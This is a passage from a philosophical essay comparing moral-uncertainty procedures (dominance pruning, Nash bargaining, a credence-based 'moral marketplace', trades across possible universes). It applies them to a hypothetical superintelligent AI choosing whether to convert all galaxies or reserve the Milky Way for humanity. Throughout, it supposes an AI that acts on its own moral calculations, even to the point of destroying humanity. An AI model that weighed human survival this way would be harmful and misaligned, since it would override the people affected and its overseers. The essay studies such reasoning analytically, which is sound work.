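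Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest ignoring dominated options, meaning those that are worse than some other option on at least one theory and better than it on none. They note that range and variance normalization could do the same by measuring each theory's spread over undominated options alone. This repair removes the atrocity, but as the second row shows, it also removes Leave, which Reserve dominates because it is just as good for humanity and far better on the impartial theory. Only Reserve and Convert remain, and they differ by a single galaxy on the impartial theory. That galaxy is now the impartial theory's entire stake, and humanity survives only on a coin toss. The reserve looked like a tiny sacrifice because the AI could also have left the whole universe unconverted, and the repair removes that comparison.

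This repair is fragile too. If the protective theory ranked Leave very slightly above Reserve, perhaps because confining humanity to one galaxy is a minor wrong, Leave would no longer be dominated. The fallback on the impartial theory would then drop to zero galaxies, and Reserve would win. A small credence in a theory that favours the atrocity would also bring the atrocity back, as Ecoffet and Lehman found with doomsday.

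The atrocity doesn't affect the lotteries in the third and fourth rows because it isn't any theory's favourite, which is a better reason for ignoring it. But they reveal an odd feature of bargaining. Leave and Reserve are equally good on the protective theory, so either could be its favourite. If its delegates would choose Leave, the impartial delegates face an even chance of losing the whole universe and will gladly give up one galaxy to avoid it. If the protective delegates would choose Reserve, the impartial delegates have nothing to gain from a deal. Humanity is therefore safer if the protective delegates would choose Leave, even though that option wastes 20 billion galaxies and they are indifferent between the two.

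Doing nothing is the most protective fallback. No agreement can be worse for humanity than Leave, so the AI may not kill anyone, whatever its credences. Every permitted option then gains nothing on the protective theory and so has a product of zero, though Reserve is the obvious choice among them. But every other theory gets the same veto. An AI with a credence of one in a trillion that all galaxies should stay natural could not convert any of them. It also could not kill one person to prevent another killing, or do anything else that ranks below inaction on some theory it takes even slightly seriously. Many people might accept this for an AI with power over the whole universe, but it is far from giving theories influence in proportion to credence.

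### Dividing the universe by credence

Another fallback treats moral theories as owners of property. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a donor torn between a theory that favours global health charities and one that favours charities for the future. The theories agree about everything else in the donor's life. An initially plausible proposal is that a donor with 60 percent credence in the first theory should give 60 percent of their donations to global health. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely recommends this split. When the value each theory assigns to donations is proportional to the amount given, it recommends giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie.

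*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops this into a "moral marketplace". Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. If the representatives make no deals, each spends their share as their theory recommends. They make a deal only if every party gains from it, and Nash's formula determines which deal they make.

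Deals matter because theories can otherwise cancel each other out. In one of their cases, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. Giving all her money to a fertility charity is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, while giving it all to a contraception charity is worth −10 on the first and 10 on the second. A malaria charity is worth 3 on both. If each theory's representative spends half the money on its favourite charity, the total is 0 on both theories. If they agree to fund the malaria charity instead, each gets 3, and Nash's formula selects this deal.

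The approach has three attractions for an AI dividing galaxies. New galaxies go to the theories in the same proportions as the old ones, so discovering them doesn't change any theory's share. An atrocity that no theory favours cannot affect the fallback, because no representative would use any resources on it. And with a credence of one in ten billion, the protective theory's representative would get two galaxies, which it could offer in exchange for the Milky Way. Two galaxies are worth twice as much as one on the impartial theory, so the other representative would accept.

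But dividing resources by credence also gives some to theories with terrible aims. With a credence of one in a billion in a theory on which suffering is good, the AI would have to give that theory's representative 20 galaxies. The other representatives would surely try to trade for them, and the more horrible the plans for those galaxies, the more they would offer. Expected choiceworthiness on a sensible scale would give such a theory practically no influence over the outcome.

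Kaczmarek and colleagues also address indivisible decisions. They imagine a man who could push George, a bystander with a heavy backpack, in front of a trolley to save two strangers. The man has 10 percent credence in a theory that favours pushing. Under one version of the marketplace, each representative holds a lottery ticket for the decision, so George has a 10 percent chance of dying. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. In a second version, the man does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, so he does not push George.

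The same choice arises if sparing humanity would threaten the AI's whole project, so that no reserve is possible. If the AI had 30 percent credence in the protective theory, humanity would have a 30 percent chance of survival under the first version and none under the second. At 51 percent credence, the second version would guarantee survival. The variance-normalizing AI could destroy humanity while 99.9 percent sure that this was gravely wrong, but in the marketplace the size of the prize never overrides a large majority of the credence.

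### How much to decide at once

Bargaining depends on the options in a different way, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters much more than the killing under utilitarianism, and much less under common-sense morality.

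If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, Nash's formula, with each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, recommends tossing a coin both times. If she treats them as a single choice among four combinations, it recommends letting the two people die and funding the work on extinction risk. She then follows each theory on the question that matters most according to that theory. Normalizing the theories on a broad scale has a similar effect.

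Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any choice of how much to decide at once is arbitrary, unless one plans for every contingency, which is impractical. Partly for this reason, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they say that neither approach is clearly better.

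Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both questions together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This is a sensible answer for people, but a superintelligence might be able to plan the use of every galaxy at once, which would favour the reserve. If it could only plan one stage at a time, it might convert the other galaxies and then face a separate choice about the Milky Way. If the fallback is each theory's worst remaining outcome and the AI has 60 percent credence in the impartial theory, humanity would then have a 40 percent chance of survival. So two AIs with identical moral beliefs could treat humanity differently because one was better at planning.

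### Trading influence between possible universes

If delegates can bargain over several decisions at once, they can also bargain over decisions in universes that might have existed. An argument from online discussions of the moral parliament applies this to the size of the universe. Before an agent knows any physics, it doesn't know how much it will be able to affect. On a theory like the impartial one, influence is worth far more in a large universe than in a small one, while on a theory about keeping promises or protecting humanity, the size may hardly matter. Both sides can therefore gain if the impartial delegates trade influence in small universes for influence in large ones.

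Suppose the reachable universe is equally likely to contain 20 billion or 20 trillion galaxies, and the AI must choose between Leave and Convert. The two theories have equal credence, and on the protective theory only humanity matters. Without a trade, each theory has an even chance of determining the choice, whichever size the universe is.

| | Galaxies converted, on average | Chance that humanity survives |
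|---|---|---|
| No trade | 5,005 billion | 50% |
| Nash's solution | about 7,500 billion | about 62.5% |

In the deal that Nash's formula selects, the AI follows the protective theory in the small universe and has about a one-in-four chance of following it in the large one. The result is better than before according to both theories. If the AI then finds itself in the small universe and keeps to the deal, humanity is safe, even though the AI's credence in the impartial theory has not fallen.

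Broad range normalization produces a similar result without a deal. On the impartial theory, the average range across the two universes is 10,010 billion galaxies, so converting the small universe counts for 0.2 percent of the average. The protective theory therefore prevails in the small universe with a credence of 0.2 percent, but needs about 67 percent in the large one. This similarity gives people who like the trade a reason to like a scale based on a fundamental prior, but it should also make people who find that scale arbitrary suspicious of the trade.

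After comparing the three utilitarian views, Forethought suggests that views with unlimited value should count for more in choices between good futures. In a footnote, it considers using this reasoning to resist that conclusion. Without knowing what the world is like, proponents of the unlimited views would want most of their influence in worlds where an agent could create more value than is possible in this one, perhaps infinitely more. They would then have very little influence over what anyone does here. This is the bargaining counterpart of the earlier result in which infinite variance left the impartial theory with no influence over finite stakes.

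The most obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. An AI that already knows the size of its universe can see that keeping the impartial theory's side of the deal gains nothing by that theory's standards, since the larger universes promised in return are not real. A defender can answer that an agent who refuses such deals follows a policy that was worse on both theories before the facts were known. But this answer works only if the agent should care how its policy looked from a state of ignorance it may never have been in. The agent also has to choose how much ignorance to imagine, because there is nothing to trade if it starts from a point where it already knows physics.

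If the AI accepts the deal anyway, it would have to keep it in both directions, and a discovery in physics that opened up far more resources could suddenly transfer control to the impartial theory. The AI would need to be very sure of its cosmology before acting, since evidence about how much it can reach is also evidence about which theory it should follow under the deal. On a theory where value grows faster than resources, influence in the largest universes is worth even more than it is on the impartial theory. If the AI had substantial credence in such a theory, the deal could give that theory control of the largest universes and leave the impartial theory with more influence in universes like this one.

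The trade also requires that scale matter little on the protective theory. This is true if only humanity matters, because there are eight billion people to protect however many galaxies surround them. If every rights-holder counts, a universe a thousand times as large could contain a thousand times as many beings to protect, and influence there would be a thousand times as valuable on the protective theory too. Neither theory would then give a reason to trade influence in the large universe for influence in the small one, so there would be no deal to keep humanity safe in either.
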